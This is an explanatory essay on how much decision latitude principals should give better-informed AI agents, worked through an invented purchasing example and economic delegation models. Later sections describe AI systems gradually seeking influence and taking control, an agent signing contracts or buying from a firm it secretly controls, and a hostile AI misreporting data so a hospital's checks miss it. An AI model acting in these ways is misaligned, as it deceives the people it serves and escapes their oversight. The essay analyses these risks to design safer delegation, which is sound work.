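# How much to let AI agents decide when they know more than the people they work for

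## What does it mean to give an agent latitude?

In delegation, one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, and bears the result of what the agent does. Shareholders delegate to directors, clients to wealth managers, and a growing number of people and firms to AI systems. Principals usually pick agents who understand the work better than they do, since that is the point of delegating. But a principal who could not have done the job herself is badly placed to judge whether the agent did it as she would have wished. After choosing an agent, she therefore still has to choose which decisions the agent may take without asking first. Those decisions make up the agent's latitude.

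AI agents are systems that use a language model to take actions such as running code, filling in forms or spending money, and they have made this second choice an everyday one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes agents that can tackle increasingly complex tasks, and it considers delegated work ranging from sub-routines that finish at once to processes that last days or weeks. *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot Actions, which books restaurants and buys tickets while the user does something else. A user who checked every step of a week-long job would save little by delegating it.

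### A weekly order

The owner of a small manufacturer buys a component every week. The right order is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100 units. It depends on the order book, scrap rates and how late the supplier is running, and only her purchasing agent can work it out. Ordering too little stops the production line, and ordering too much ties up cash in stock. For now, it doesn't matter whether the agent is an employee or an AI system.

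The knowledge gap is what the agent knows about the task and the owner does not. Here it is as wide as it can be, since the owner knows only the range. A divergence is the difference between what the agent chooses and what the principal would choose with the same knowledge. If the right order this week is 70 and the agent orders 80, the divergence is 10 units. An order of 70 may surprise an owner who expected 50, but if she would have ordered 70 herself after seeing the agent's figures, there is a knowledge gap but no divergence.

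A lean is a divergence that always goes in the same direction. For example, a purchasing agent who hears complaints when the line stops but never sees the storage bill may order 10 units too many every week. An agent who rounds to the nearest full pallet also diverges but does not lean, because rounding sometimes raises the order and sometimes lowers it. Economists have mostly studied the lean. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) uses a set-up that matches the weekly order almost exactly: a decision about size, a state of the world that only the agent observes, and an agent who always prefers to go a fixed amount higher than the principal. Alonso and Matouschek have in mind investment budgets and managers who like to build empires.

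### Five arrangements

The owner can organise the weekly order in at least five ways. The table lists them from least latitude to most, with the result of each for a week in which the right number is 70 and the agent would pick 80.

| Arrangement | What the owner does | Order placed |
|---|---|---|
| Decides alone | Picks a number from what she knows herself | 50, the middle of the range |
| Consults | Asks the agent, then picks the number | Between 50 and 80, depending on how far she trusts the answer |
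| Keeps a veto | Lets the agent pick, and may block the pick | 80, or a fallback of 50 if she blocks it |
| Delegates within bounds | Fixes a ceiling of 75 beforehand | 75 |
| Hands over fully | Nothing until the invoice arrives | 80 |

Consulting is not clearly the best option. An owner who knows about the lean can take 10 off the agent's request, but an agent who expects the deduction can ask for 10 more. In the standard model of such talk, which Alonso and Matouschek build on, the agent ends up conveying only a rough range.

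A principal can veto an act before or after the agent takes it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, describe a version in which the agent needs no approval to start, but the principal may review the matter later and stop it. She then steps in only when she would lose more by letting it stand than by reversing it. How well this works depends on whether the task can be undone. Tomašev and colleagues separate reversible work, such as drafting an email, from work with irreversible effects, such as sending the email or deleting a database. An owner who reviews the order on Thursday can still cancel it if the supplier accepts cancellations until Friday, but not if orders bind at once.

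Bounded delegation is common in firms. Alonso and Matouschek note from studies of capital budgeting that many firms let a division manager approve investments up to a certain size and leave larger ones to a superior. Escalation means passing a decision back up because it falls outside one's latitude. For example, an agent who wants 80 units under a ceiling of 75 takes the case to the owner instead of stopping at 75. Mateescu suggests similar limits for AI agents: spending caps, categories of decision, and contexts in which the system must seek new authorisation.

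Researchers disagree about whether the last row of the table can exist inside a firm. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that it cannot, because a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. They see latitude below the top as an informal promise that lasts as long as both sides find it worth keeping. Aghion and Tirole allow that a contract or corporate charter can give an agent an irrevocable right to make a particular decision. Nobody seems to want to give AI agents irrevocable authority. Mateescu holds that delegation is legitimate only if the user can suspend, change or withdraw the authority.

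Engineers drew up ladders like this one well before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of AI agents that organisations build for themselves, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. It adopts a newer scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which has five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the third level, the agent leads and asks the user for advice, which is the reverse of the consulting in the table. An observer can only watch the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

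Feng and colleagues also insist that an agent's latitude is a design decision, separate from its ability. A highly capable agent has little latitude if it must check with its user before each action, while a simple agent can have a great deal if its job is narrow and safe. Even if the owner's agent is the best forecaster in the industry, that does not mean it should place the order.

### Who decides on paper, and who decides in fact

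The table lists who holds the right to decide, but someone else's judgement may prevail. Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority, and they observe that different people often hold the two. Shareholders have limited control over their board, the top executives may control the board, and the executives often approve the divisions' proposals with little scrutiny.

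Suppose the agent sends the owner a number every Monday and she always signs it. Her signature is an exercise of formal authority, but the agent has the real authority, since the number would have been the same without her. She may have good reason to sign. If she knows nothing about the week's demand and rejects the number, she has to replace it with her own guess, which will probably be worse. Aghion and Tirole show that a poorly informed principal does best to approve the proposal if the agent is much better informed and the two parties' aims do not conflict too much.

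Real authority therefore belongs to whoever has the information, and getting information takes time. If the owner studies only one order in five closely enough to form her own view, and the agent has done the work every week, the agent in effect decides the other four. If she takes on three more factories, the agent will decide nearly all of them, even though nobody's job description has changed. Urgency also shifts real authority to the agent. In an example from Aghion and Tirole, directors who wait for the annual report before taking an interest usually have no choice but to approve it.

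Even an owner who knows nothing can benefit from requiring her signature. She can withhold it until the agent proves that the proposal is not one of the disastrous ones, for example by showing her on the warehouse plan that 80 units will fit. Aghion and Tirole mention this case in a footnote. Withholding her signature helps only if the agent can give her evidence she can verify, rather than just an opinion.

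The same thing can happen with an AI agent and a human approver. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of their fourth level, where the user does little except approve consequential actions. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority even where managers keep the final say. For example, an agent that gives an owner a choice between 78, 80 and 82 units has already made most of the decision.

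Park adds the developer, which trains the model, as a party missing from the owner's story. An employee answers to the firm, but an AI agent arrives with behaviour that the developer trained into it. The deployer, which is the organisation that puts the agent to work, and the user, who instructs it, can adjust the agent only within the range that this training leaves open. Park compared versions of one openly available model before and after the training that fits a model to its developer's values, and found the later version much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave it a legitimate reason to. The test used invented business scenarios with two options each, so it gives little evidence of how often a real deployer would run into this limit. But the developer may hold some of the real authority over a deployed agent, even though it never hears about the order.

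### What the owner knows and the agent does not

So far, the owner in the example has known nothing that the agent doesn't. Suppose she has privately agreed to sell the building and must clear the stock by the end of the month, so the right order is now 20. The agent, who hasn't heard about the sale, makes no mistakes with the figures and orders 70. By the definition above, there is no divergence, because the owner would also have ordered 70 if she had only the agent's information. The 50 surplus units come from a second information gap, in which the owner knows something the agent doesn't.

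Most delegated decisions require knowledge of both the task and the principal's circumstances. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) gives the example of a buyer who uses a shopping agent and can observe her own preferences but not market trends.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows how much damage this split in knowledge can do even when the robot and the human share exactly the same goal. In Tong's invented warehouse, a robot proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf. Its sensors have detected a failing bracket that the floor operator cannot see, but only she knows how she weighs speed against accidents. She values the retrieval at +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, and she puts the chance of a bad shelf at 30%. The expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so she would let the robot go ahead even if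 it stopped to ask. Asking would reduce the pair's payoff by 100 and change nothing, so the robot goes ahead without asking and the load falls. If both treated a question as a warning, the operator would halt the job and prevent the accident.

An AI agent is likely to be strong on the first kind of knowledge and weak on the second. A purchasing clerk may hear in the canteen that the building is being sold, but an AI agent has only its instructions and whatever files somebody has connected. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which a client instructs a wealth manager, who then instructs an AI system. The system can end up with the least direct access to the private facts its task depends on, and it may fill the gaps with defaults from its training without telling anyone. In a simulation of eight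 decisions for four made-up clients, the software followed the instructions it had in every case. But leaving the clients' debts out of those instructions produced two portfolios that broke the clients' liquidity requirements, and passing on the wrong weights between client and manager changed four choices.

Tests suggest that current agents do not reliably notice what is missing from their instructions. *AM-Bench* (2026), which gives agents incomplete instructions, found that they comply less when constraints are unclear and seldom ask about them. *π-Bench* (2026) found that personal assistants completed the explicit request but left unstated requirements unmet until the user spelled them out. In one scenario from *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a user wants help with captions during a lecture. Most agents turned on captions on the phone without checking which device was playing the lecture,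 and that check made the difference between success and failure. Test designers leave out information on purpose, so these results show a weakness but not how often it causes problems in ordinary work.

The obvious remedy is to tell the agent more, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that tasks which need a lot of background also expose more private information, and an owner may have good reasons to keep the sale of a building quiet. The alternative is a rule for what the agent may do when it lacks a fact. Financial law already has such rules, but the owner of a small manufacturer has to write her own. Kurz and colleagues explain that EU rules bar an adviser from recommending an investment when necessary information about the client is missing, whereas the Swiss provision they examine requires the provider to warn the client that it cannot assess suitability.

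### What latitude buys and what it costs

American agency law assumes that control over an agent will be incomplete. *The Restatement of Agency*, as quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), explains that no agent is an automaton who executes commands perfectly. An AI agent is an automaton, but control over it is still incomplete because the principal cannot write commands that cover what she does not know. To use the agent's knowledge, she has to leave some of the choices to it.

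Leaving the building sale aside, suppose that each unit too many or too few costs the owner the same amount. If she decides alone and orders 50 every week, she misses the right number by 25 units on average, but if she delegates to an agent who always orders 10 too many, she misses by only 10. Delegating is much better for her, even though every order is wrong. If the agent always ordered 30 too many, she would do better to keep ordering 50.

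Giving an agent latitude over one activity can also get the principal franker advice about another, if the two activities complement each other (Alonso 2009, *Strategic control and strategic communication*). More generally, Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that a principal does better to hand a decision to the agent than to consult the agent and decide herself, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her own uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually leaves her worse off than handing over the decision outright, unless the conflict is extreme.

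## When should the better-informed agent decide?

Economists answer this question by calculating the loss under each arrangement. For the weekly order, they need three assumptions. First, the right order is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 units. Second, the agent knows the right order exactly but always wants to order a fixed number of units more, and the owner knows that number. Third, the loss is the square of the error, so missing by 20 units is four times as bad as missing by 10. Duke University (2025) teaches the same model with shareholders who want investment to match the firm's prospects and a manager who wants to invest more than that.

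The table shows the owner's average weekly loss, in squared units, for three sizes of lean.

| Arrangement | Lean of 10 | Lean of 20 | Lean of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides alone | 833 | 833 | 833 |
| Consults a strategic agent | 308 | 608 | 833 |
| Hands over fully | 100 | 400 | 900 |
| Hands over with a ceiling of 90, 80 or 70 | 87 | 293 | 540 |

The square root of a loss gives the typical miss in units, so a loss of 833 means missing by about 29 units and a loss of 87 means missing by about 9. Handing over with a ceiling has the lowest loss in every column. With a lean of 10, consulting produces three times the loss of letting the agent order freely, even though it sounds like the prudent compromise.

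### Deciding alone or handing over

An owner who knows only the range does best to order 50. Her average loss is then the variance of the right order, which is W²/12 when the right order is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width W. Here W is 100, so her average loss is 10,000/12, or about 833. If she hands the decision over fully, every order is too high by the lean, b, so she loses b² each week, or 100, 400 or 900 for leans of 10, 20 and 30.

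Full handover therefore beats deciding alone when b² is less than W²/12, or equivalently when the lean is less than the width of her uncertainty divided by √12. If that width is 100 units, the threshold is 28.9, so full handover is better for leans of 10 and 20 but slightly worse for a lean of 30.

Suppose demand becomes more erratic, so the right order can now be anywhere from 0 to 200. Deciding alone costs the owner 3,333, while an agent who leans by 30 still costs her 900. She should now let that agent decide, even though she was right to refuse before and the agent hasn't improved. If she instead learns enough to narrow the range to 50 units, deciding alone costs only 208, and she should take the order back from an agent who leans by 15. Laussel and Long (2019) find a similar pattern in a model of voters who write a constitution to limit a future politician. The more uncertain the state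 of the world, the wider the range of policies the voters should allow.

All of this assumes that the lean stays the same as the knowledge gap widens. If the lean grows in proportion to the gap, widening the gap doesn't change which of the two arrangements is better. So someone who gives an agent more latitude just because it knows more is also assuming that its lean doesn't grow as fast as the gap.

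Squaring the error matters less. If the loss were the number of units missed, the threshold would be 25 instead of 28.9. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, which makes the owner risk-averse, but *Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz, 2004) shows that surprisingly few results in the delegation literature depend on risk aversion.

### Why a strategic agent's advice loses detail

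If the agent honestly reported the right order, the owner would lose nothing by consulting it. But an agent that expects her to reduce its order will ask for more to make up for the cut, so she can't trust any exact figure it gives.

Vaguer reports can still be credible. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in equilibrium the agent divides the range of possible values into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the true one. An agent who wants 10 extra units would exaggerate an exact figure by 10. But if the agent can only report "low" or "high", exaggerating may raise the order by 50 units, which is more than the agent wants.

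Suppose the agent has a lean of 10 and can report only "low" or "high", with the border between them at x. The owner's best order is x/2 after "low" and (x + 100)/2 after "high", the middle of each interval. The border holds only if an agent who sees a right order of exactly x doesn't care which report to give. That agent wants x + 10 units, so x + 10 must be halfway between the two orders. The midpoint is x/2 + 25, which gives x = 30. The owner therefore orders 15 after "low" and 65 after "high". When the right order is 30, the agent wants 40 units, which is 25 away from either order. The agent prefers 15 when the right order is below 30 and 65 when it is above 30, so it has no reason to lie.

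MIT OpenCourseWare gives the general rule that the owner's expected loss is the variance that remains after she hears the report. A report of "low" comes in 30% of weeks and leaves an interval 30 units wide, with a variance of 75. A report of "high" comes in the other 70% and leaves an interval 70 units wide, with a variance of 408. Her expected loss is therefore 0.3 × 75 + 0.7 × 408, or about 308.

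For a lean of b, the border is at 50 − 2b. With a lean of 20 it drops to 10, so the agent says "high" in nine weeks out of ten and the loss rises to 608. Once the lean reaches 25, the border is at zero or below, so the agent claims high demand every week, the owner learns nothing, and her loss returns to 833.

A smaller lean allows more intervals, but not many more. The same condition at each border makes every interval wider than the one below it by four times the lean. With a lean of 10, three intervals would need more than 0 + 40 + 80 = 120 units, and the range has only 100. With a lean of 5, three intervals fit, about 13, 33 and 53 units wide, and consulting leaves an average squared error of 159. Even with a lean of 1, the agent can convey at most seven intervals, which leaves an average squared error of 33. The narrowest intervals are at the bottom of the range, because an agent who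 always wants more is most believable when asking for little.

These figures are also the best that consulting can achieve between strategic parties. According to the theorem in slides from Columbia University, whenever the two sides can settle on some number of intervals, they can also settle on any smaller number, including just one, in which case the agent's reports mean nothing and the owner ignores them.

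The case against consulting depends on the agent adjusting its advice to how the owner uses it. If a piece of software adds 10 units to its recommendation every week, regardless of what the owner does with the number, she can subtract 10 and lose nothing. Consulting would then be better than every other option in the table.

### Why handing over beats consulting

With N intervals, the loss from consulting is W²/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. For two intervals, this is 208 + b², which is 208 more than the loss from full handover whether the lean is 10 or 20. Adding intervals shrinks the first term but raises the multiplier on b², which is 1 with two intervals and 8/3 with three. With two or more intervals, the total is therefore always more than b², the loss from handing over. Handing over is thus better whenever the advice carries any information, which is Dessein's result in *Authority and Communication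 in Organizations* applied to this case. With leans between 25 and 28.9, the advice is worthless, but handing over still beats deciding alone.

Consulting the agent makes the owner's orders right on average, but she loses the detail in what the agent knows, and that detail is worth more to her than correcting the agent's lean. Consulting is also worse for the agent. Under the formula in the MIT notes, the agent's loss is the owner's loss plus b², where b is the lean, so a lean of 10 gives a loss of 408. An agent that chooses the orders itself loses nothing, so both sides gain when the owner lets the agent order.

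Dessein also identifies cases in which the principal does best to hand the decision to an intermediary. Suppose the purchasing agent leans by 30, and the owner lets a deputy who leans by 15 place the order after consulting the agent. The agent and the deputy are only 15 units apart, so the agent can tell the deputy something useful. The owner's loss is then 658, of which 433 comes from the remaining uncertainty and 225 from the deputy's own lean. She would lose 833 by deciding alone and 900 by handing the decision to the agent. A ceiling of 70 would reduce her loss to 540, but some owners can find a sensible deputy more easily than they can enforce a ceiling.

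### Where to put the ceiling

If the owner sets a ceiling of c units, the agent hits it whenever the right order is above c − b. In all other weeks the ceiling changes nothing. She should therefore set c to the best fixed order for the weeks in which the ceiling binds, which is the average of the right orders in those weeks. Those orders run from c − b to 100, so c = (c − b + 100)/2, which gives c = 100 − b.

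With a lean of 10, the best ceiling is 90. It takes effect when the right order is between 80 and 100, which happens in one week out of five. The order in those weeks is 90, and the average loss is 20²/12, or 33. In the other weeks the loss is still 100, so the overall average is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 33, or 87. With a lean of 20, the best ceiling is 80, which takes effect in 40% of weeks, and the average loss is 293. With a lean of 30, the best ceiling is 70, which takes effect in 60% of weeks, and the average loss is 540.

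Letting the agent decide under a ceiling is better than having the owner decide alone whenever the agent's lean is below 50. At a lean of 50, the best ceiling is also 50, and the agent chooses it every week, so the owner is in effect deciding alone. An agent who leans by 30 or 40 shouldn't decide without a limit, but should still have some discretion.

The owner can easily set the ceiling too low. In the earlier example, a ceiling of 75 cut the error from 10 units to 5 in a week when the right order was 70. But over all weeks, she loses 120 with that ceiling and only 100 with no ceiling. With a lean of 10, any ceiling below 80 is worse than none, because she loses more from shortages in busy weeks than she gains from removing the padding.

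More elaborate rules don't help under these assumptions. If the owner bans orders between 40 and 60, an agent who wants 45 will order 40, and one who wants 57 will order 60. The ban rounds orders up as often as down, so it leaves the lean in place and only adds noise, which raises the owner's average loss by 33 in the weeks it affects. Consulting is a more extreme version of the same mistake. With a lean of 10, an owner who listens to "low" and "high" gets the same orders as one who lets the agent choose between 15 and 65 and bans everything else.

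*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) traces how economists arrived at this. In 1977, Holmström proved that under these assumptions the best set of permitted decisions is an unbroken interval. Melumad and Shibano showed in 1991 that this remains true when the agent's lean varies with the state of the world, unless it varies a great deal, in which case the best rule leaves the agent two options. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, characterised the best set much more generally and found that an interval is optimal when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

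When some orders are more likely than others, the formula of 100 minus the lean no longer applies, but the same reasoning does. Under Ball and Gao's condition, the ceiling should be the decision the principal would choose knowing only that the ceiling binds. Their result also requires that the likelihood of larger orders not fall too steeply, though a smaller lean allows a steeper fall.

The owner also has to keep her word. If an agent with a lean of 10 orders 60 units, she can work out that the right number is 50, and she will be tempted to cut the order. If she does, the agent will ask for more next time and they will be back to consulting. In the published version of their work on relational delegation, Alonso and Matouschek vary how far the principal can commit herself. They find that a ceiling is best for small leans under any smooth distribution of the right order. Full handover, which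 they call outsourcing, can be best only if her power to commit is small enough. An owner who can't stop herself from interfering may do better to give up the power to overrule the agent.

### When the agent still has to find out

So far, the agent has known the right order from the start. Often the agent has to work to find out, and Aghion and Tirole build their model around this problem. Their agent chooses between projects, so picking a new supplier is a closer example than the weekly order. All the suppliers look alike until someone investigates them, and a few would be ruinous, so nobody wants to choose blindly. The owner and the agent both investigate, and the harder each works, the more likely each is to learn which supplier is which.

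If the owner keeps the last word, the agent's findings matter only when she has found nothing herself. If E is the chance that she is informed, the agent works until the added burden of a slightly better chance of success equals (1 − E) times its private benefit from getting its favourite supplier. If the owner lets the agent decide, the multiplier rises to 1 − βE, where β is the share of that benefit the agent would still get from her favourite supplier. Since β is normally below 1, the agent works harder when she can't overrule it.

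Suppose the owner is informed half the time, her favourite supplier is worth half as much to the agent as the agent's own favourite, and the agent works just hard enough for its chance of success to equal the multiplier. The agent then succeeds 50% of the time if she keeps the decision and 75% of the time if she gives it to the agent. Suppose also that her favourite is worth 100 to her and the agent's favourite is worth 90 to her. Keeping the decision is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 90, or 72.5. Giving it to the agent is worth 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 100, or 80, because the agent still accepts her suggestion, if she has one, when it has found nothing itself. If the agent's favourite is worth only 50 to her, keeping the decision is worth 62.5 and giving it to the agent is worth 50, so she should keep it.

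As a short cut, Aghion and Tirole suggest that the owner should keep the decision if her chance of being informed is at least as high as the fraction of the full value that she gets from the agent's favourite option. They therefore expect firms to keep decisions in their core business at the top, where people know those activities well from experience. When the main concern is whether the agent will take the job, they expect principals to give away decisions that matter little to them and a lot to the agent.

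More checking makes people behave better when everyone knows beforehand what counts as wrong, as in the models of embezzlement and tax evasion that Aghion and Tirole contrast with their own. It discourages effort when the agent's job is to come up with something, because it lowers the chance that the agent's work will make any difference. A busy principal can even get more out of her agents than one with time to spare. She endorses more second-best projects, but her agents show more initiative because they know she will seldom step in.

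There is an exception when the agent already knows of an option that is comfortable for it but would hurt the principal, such as a supplier run by an old friend. Delegating the decision could then reduce the agent's effort, because it can take that option without investigating anything. The principal can prevent this by ruling out that option and letting the agent choose among the rest.

The discouragement effect occurs only if the agent finds the work burdensome and cares whose choice prevails. It is unclear whether either is true of an AI agent.

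### Choosing an agent who agrees with you

In every row of the table where the agent has a say, the owner does at least as well with a smaller lean. Political scientists call this idea the ally principle. Gersen and Vermeule (2012), in *Delegating to Enemies*, define it as the claim that, all else equal, principals will rationally delegate more authority to agents who share their preferences. For example, a legislature should give more power to a committee or agency that shares its goals. The best ceiling also follows this principle, falling by one unit for each extra unit of lean.

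Gersen and Vermeule argue that public law wrongly treats the principle as universal. They describe cases from history and institutional practice in which principals rationally hand authority to opponents, or to agents whose preferences are still uncertain.

Ball and Gao prove one exception. Their agent is biased upward and, like Aghion and Tirole's, has to work to learn the state of the world. The principal can't see how hard the agent works, but she can choose which decisions to permit. When the bias is small, her best rule sets a ceiling and bans the decision the agent would make without doing any work. For a range of costs of effort, she then does better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one.

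The weekly order shows why. An unbiased agent who hasn't studied the week would order 50, just as the owner would. The owner can penalize ignorance by banning orders between 40 and 60. The uninformed agent then has to order 40 or 60, which raises the expected loss from 833 to 933 for both the agent and the owner.

An agent with a lean of 2 units would order 52 without studying the week. If the owner bans everything from just above 42 to just above 62, the agent has to drop to 42. That is 10 units from what it wants, so its incentive to study is as strong as before. But 42 is only 8 units from the owner's best guess, so when the agent has learned nothing, her loss is 897 instead of 933, a reduction of 36. When the agent has learned the right order, the lean adds 4 to her loss. Her average loss is therefore lower than with an agent that has no lean, unless the agent is informed more than nine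 weeks out of ten.

The exception applies only when the agent's lean is small and the agent needs an incentive to investigate. If the agent already knows the right order, the owner has no reason to ban anything in the middle of the range and should prefer an agent with no lean.

### Does a much cleverer agent take much more?

In the model, a wider knowledge gap is a reason to give the agent more latitude. Many writers on AI safety worry that delegation will go badly wrong once agents understand far more than the people they work for. The economist Robin Hanson challenged them in 2019 in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a gradual loss of human control. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems become very good at pursuing whatever people can easily measure, such as profits or the number of complaints, while people become less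 able to get what they actually want. Some systems also come to seek influence for its own sake.

Hanson treats this as a claim about agency rents, the extra gains agents can make because their principals can't see everything they know and do. He finds it plausible that rents grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so people who delegate twice as much would lose about twice as much to their agents and still come out ahead. Research on agency has found many things that make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy information about results, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can coordinate. According to Hanson, it hasn't found that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else equal. Its models usually assume perfectly rational agents and typically produce modest rents. He doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would be better off choosing stupid advisers. In his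 view, the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks AI is radically different.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong answered with real child monarchs in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*. Edward V of England's protector, Richard III, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, lost his throne after 36 days when his main administrator removed him. Armstrong argues that economists study agents who work under strong institutions that punish serious misconduct, and that Hanson's conclusion holds only if such institutions can also restrain powerful AI agents. These cases don't show that clever advisers are the problem, though. As a commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out, advisers have overthrown plenty of adult rulers too, so we would need to know whether they overthrow children more often.

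Christiano objected that in the standard models, the principal and the agent are both perfectly rational. He thinks a gap in intelligence should work much like a gap in information. Hanson replied that only certain kinds of information cause trouble, such as what agents know about their own ability and effort. He added that models with a less rational principal do exist and don't show huge extra rents. When a reader asked for examples, Hanson linked three papers, but the reader found that none paired a limited principal with a fully rational agent. Economists seem to have written very little about that case.

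In the weekly order example, the owner never has to lose more than 833 on average, however clever the agent is, because she can always order 50 herself. But that guarantee relies on her knowing everything the agent could do, which in the model is only to choose how many units to order. A cleverer agent might also sign a ten-year contract in her name, or buy from a company it secretly controls. If she hasn't thought to ban such actions, her loss has no obvious limit. No calculation within the model can reveal whether she has overlooked something, because the list of possible actions is one of the model's assumptions. Hanson describes the standard models correctly, but they provide little reassurance about an agent that can think of actions its principal can't.

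It is still unclear how large the rents would be, even if nothing so dramatic happens. Harder tasks and weaker monitoring would tend to raise them, while competition would tend to lower them. Competition between AI agents could be fierce, since copying a program is much easier than training another employee. Christiano has since said that his scenario doesn't need unusually large rents. AI agents that earn ordinary rents and keep them could gradually gain more influence than people have, and the harm would come later, from what they do with that influence outside their assigned tasks.

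## What if the agent's aims are unknown?

The owner could set her ceiling at 100 minus the lean only because she knew the lean. She might learn an employee's lean from years of past orders. With a new AI system she may have no such record, and she may not even know whether it orders too many or too few. In some models where the lean is unknown, the principal assigns probabilities to what the agent might want. In others, she guards against the worst case or tests the agent before it does any real work.

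### A lean of unknown size or direction

Suppose the owner knows that the agent is always off by 20 units but not in which direction, so she can't correct its advice. She can still set both a ceiling of 80, which restrains an agent who pads the orders, and a floor of 20, which restrains one who trims them. Neither limit affects the other kind of agent, because the trimmer never wants more than 80 units and the padder never wants fewer than 20. Her average loss is 293 with either agent, the same as if she knew the direction.

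Not knowing the size of the lean adds more to her loss. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0 or 40. If she could tell which, she would set no ceiling in the first case and a ceiling of 60 in the second, and her loss would average 373. Since she can't tell, she needs one ceiling for both. It should still equal the average right order in the weeks when it binds, now counting both possible agents. That gives a ceiling of about 72 and a loss of 436. With full handover, her loss would be 800.

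The preliminary paper *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies AI agents with the same squared-error loss. It distinguishes the average of the possible leans from their spread, and treats a narrow spread as a measure of how well people understand what a training method produces. Under full handover, the expected loss is the square of the average lean plus the variance of the lean, so an agent whose possible leans average zero can still cause a large loss. In the example, the expected loss is 400 + 400, twice the loss from a lean known to be 20.

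### An agent that may be an enemy

These calculations need probabilities, which are hard to obtain for a new AI system. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) does not use them. In its model, a hospital decides which patients should have a risky procedure. The hospital's payoff is +1 for treating a patient who needs the procedure, −1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for leaving a patient untreated. An AI has extra data, such as lab values, that may reveal who needs the procedure. The AI is either a friend that tries to maximize the hospital's payoff or a foe that tries to minimize it.

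Suppose the hospital knows that 40% of patients need the procedure but not which ones. Without the AI, it should treat nobody and get a payoff of 0, because treating everybody would give 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2 per patient. If it follows the AI's recommendations, a friend with good data will have it treat the right 40%, for a payoff of +0.4, while a foe will have it treat the other 60%, for −0.6. A hospital that puts a weight w on the best case should therefore rely on the AI only if 0.4w is more than 0.6(1 − w), so w must be above 60%.

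Checking the AI's claims against the hospital's own records may not expose a foe. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, Fudenberg and Liang (2025), the AI reports how the extra data relate to need. Suppose the data split the patients into groups of 60% and 40%, and the patients who need treatment are exactly the smaller group. A foe reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, which matches the share of patients in the records who need treatment, so the hospital treats everyone in the larger group, none of whom need it.

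The hospital can't check how the AI uses the data, because it doesn't know how the data relate to need, but it can count treatments. In the latest version of the model, the hospital fixes the share of patients who get the procedure and lets the AI choose which patients. Fixing the share at 40% doesn't hinder a friend, which would never treat more than that anyway. It also limits a foe to mistreating 40% of patients instead of 60%. The table shows this case and three others, with payoffs per patient.

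| What the AI may do | Best case | Worst case | Reliance pays if the best case has a weight above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend treatment for anyone | +0.40 | −0.60 | 60% |
| Choose 40% of patients | +0.40 | −0.40 | 50% |
| Choose 10% of patients | +0.10 | −0.10 | 50% |
| Choose 25% of patients, using restricted data | +0.25 | −0.15 | 37.5% |

Lowering the share from 40% to 10% shrinks the possible gain and the possible loss in the same proportion. A hospital that weighs only the best case against the worst will therefore either rely on the AI for the full 40% or ignore it. A smaller share suits a hospital that couldn't survive the worst case at 40%. In the earlier version, the designer limits the share by choosing which facts the AI sees. If 25% of patients need treatment and the only extra fact separates 1% of patients from the other 99%, a hostile AI can get at most that 1% mistreated.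 It can't claim that most of the 99% need treatment, because the records rule that out.

The odds improve when the hospital also limits what the data can prove. In the last row, the AI sees a test that confirms need when positive but still leaves a 20% chance of need when negative. A quarter of patients test positive, which fits the 40% rate of need in the records, since 25% plus a fifth of the remaining 75% is 40%. A friend treats the quarter who tested positive. A foe treats the same number of patients who tested negative, but one in five of them needs the procedure anyway, so the loss is only 0.15. Fudenberg and Liang prove that this pattern is general. When most patients don't need treatment, the hospital can let the data confirm need as strongly as possible and should consider limiting only how firmly the data can rule it out. When most patients do need treatment, the reverse holds.

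In the hospital example, 52% of the youngest patients, 70% of the middle group and 10% of the oldest need the procedure. As the hospital becomes more worried about the worst case, it stops relying on the AI first for the oldest group, then for the middle group, and last for the youngest. It has the least to lose by relying on the AI for the youngest group, because its own best guess there is hardly better than a coin toss. By the model's formulas, some reliance is worthwhile for that group once the hospital gives the best case a weight of about 4%, compared with 29% for the middle group and 44% for the oldest. When the agent's bias is known, a principal who knows less should likewise delegate more.

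The weight differs from the probability that the AI is friendly because the best case also requires the data to predict need perfectly. With useless data and a fixed share of 40%, even a friendly AI can only pick patients at random, which is worth 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.6), or −0.08 per patient. The model also allows only perfect friends and perfect foes, which excludes a purchasing agent who pads the order. Fudenberg and Liang leave such partial alignment to future work.

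### One kind of decision, or every kind

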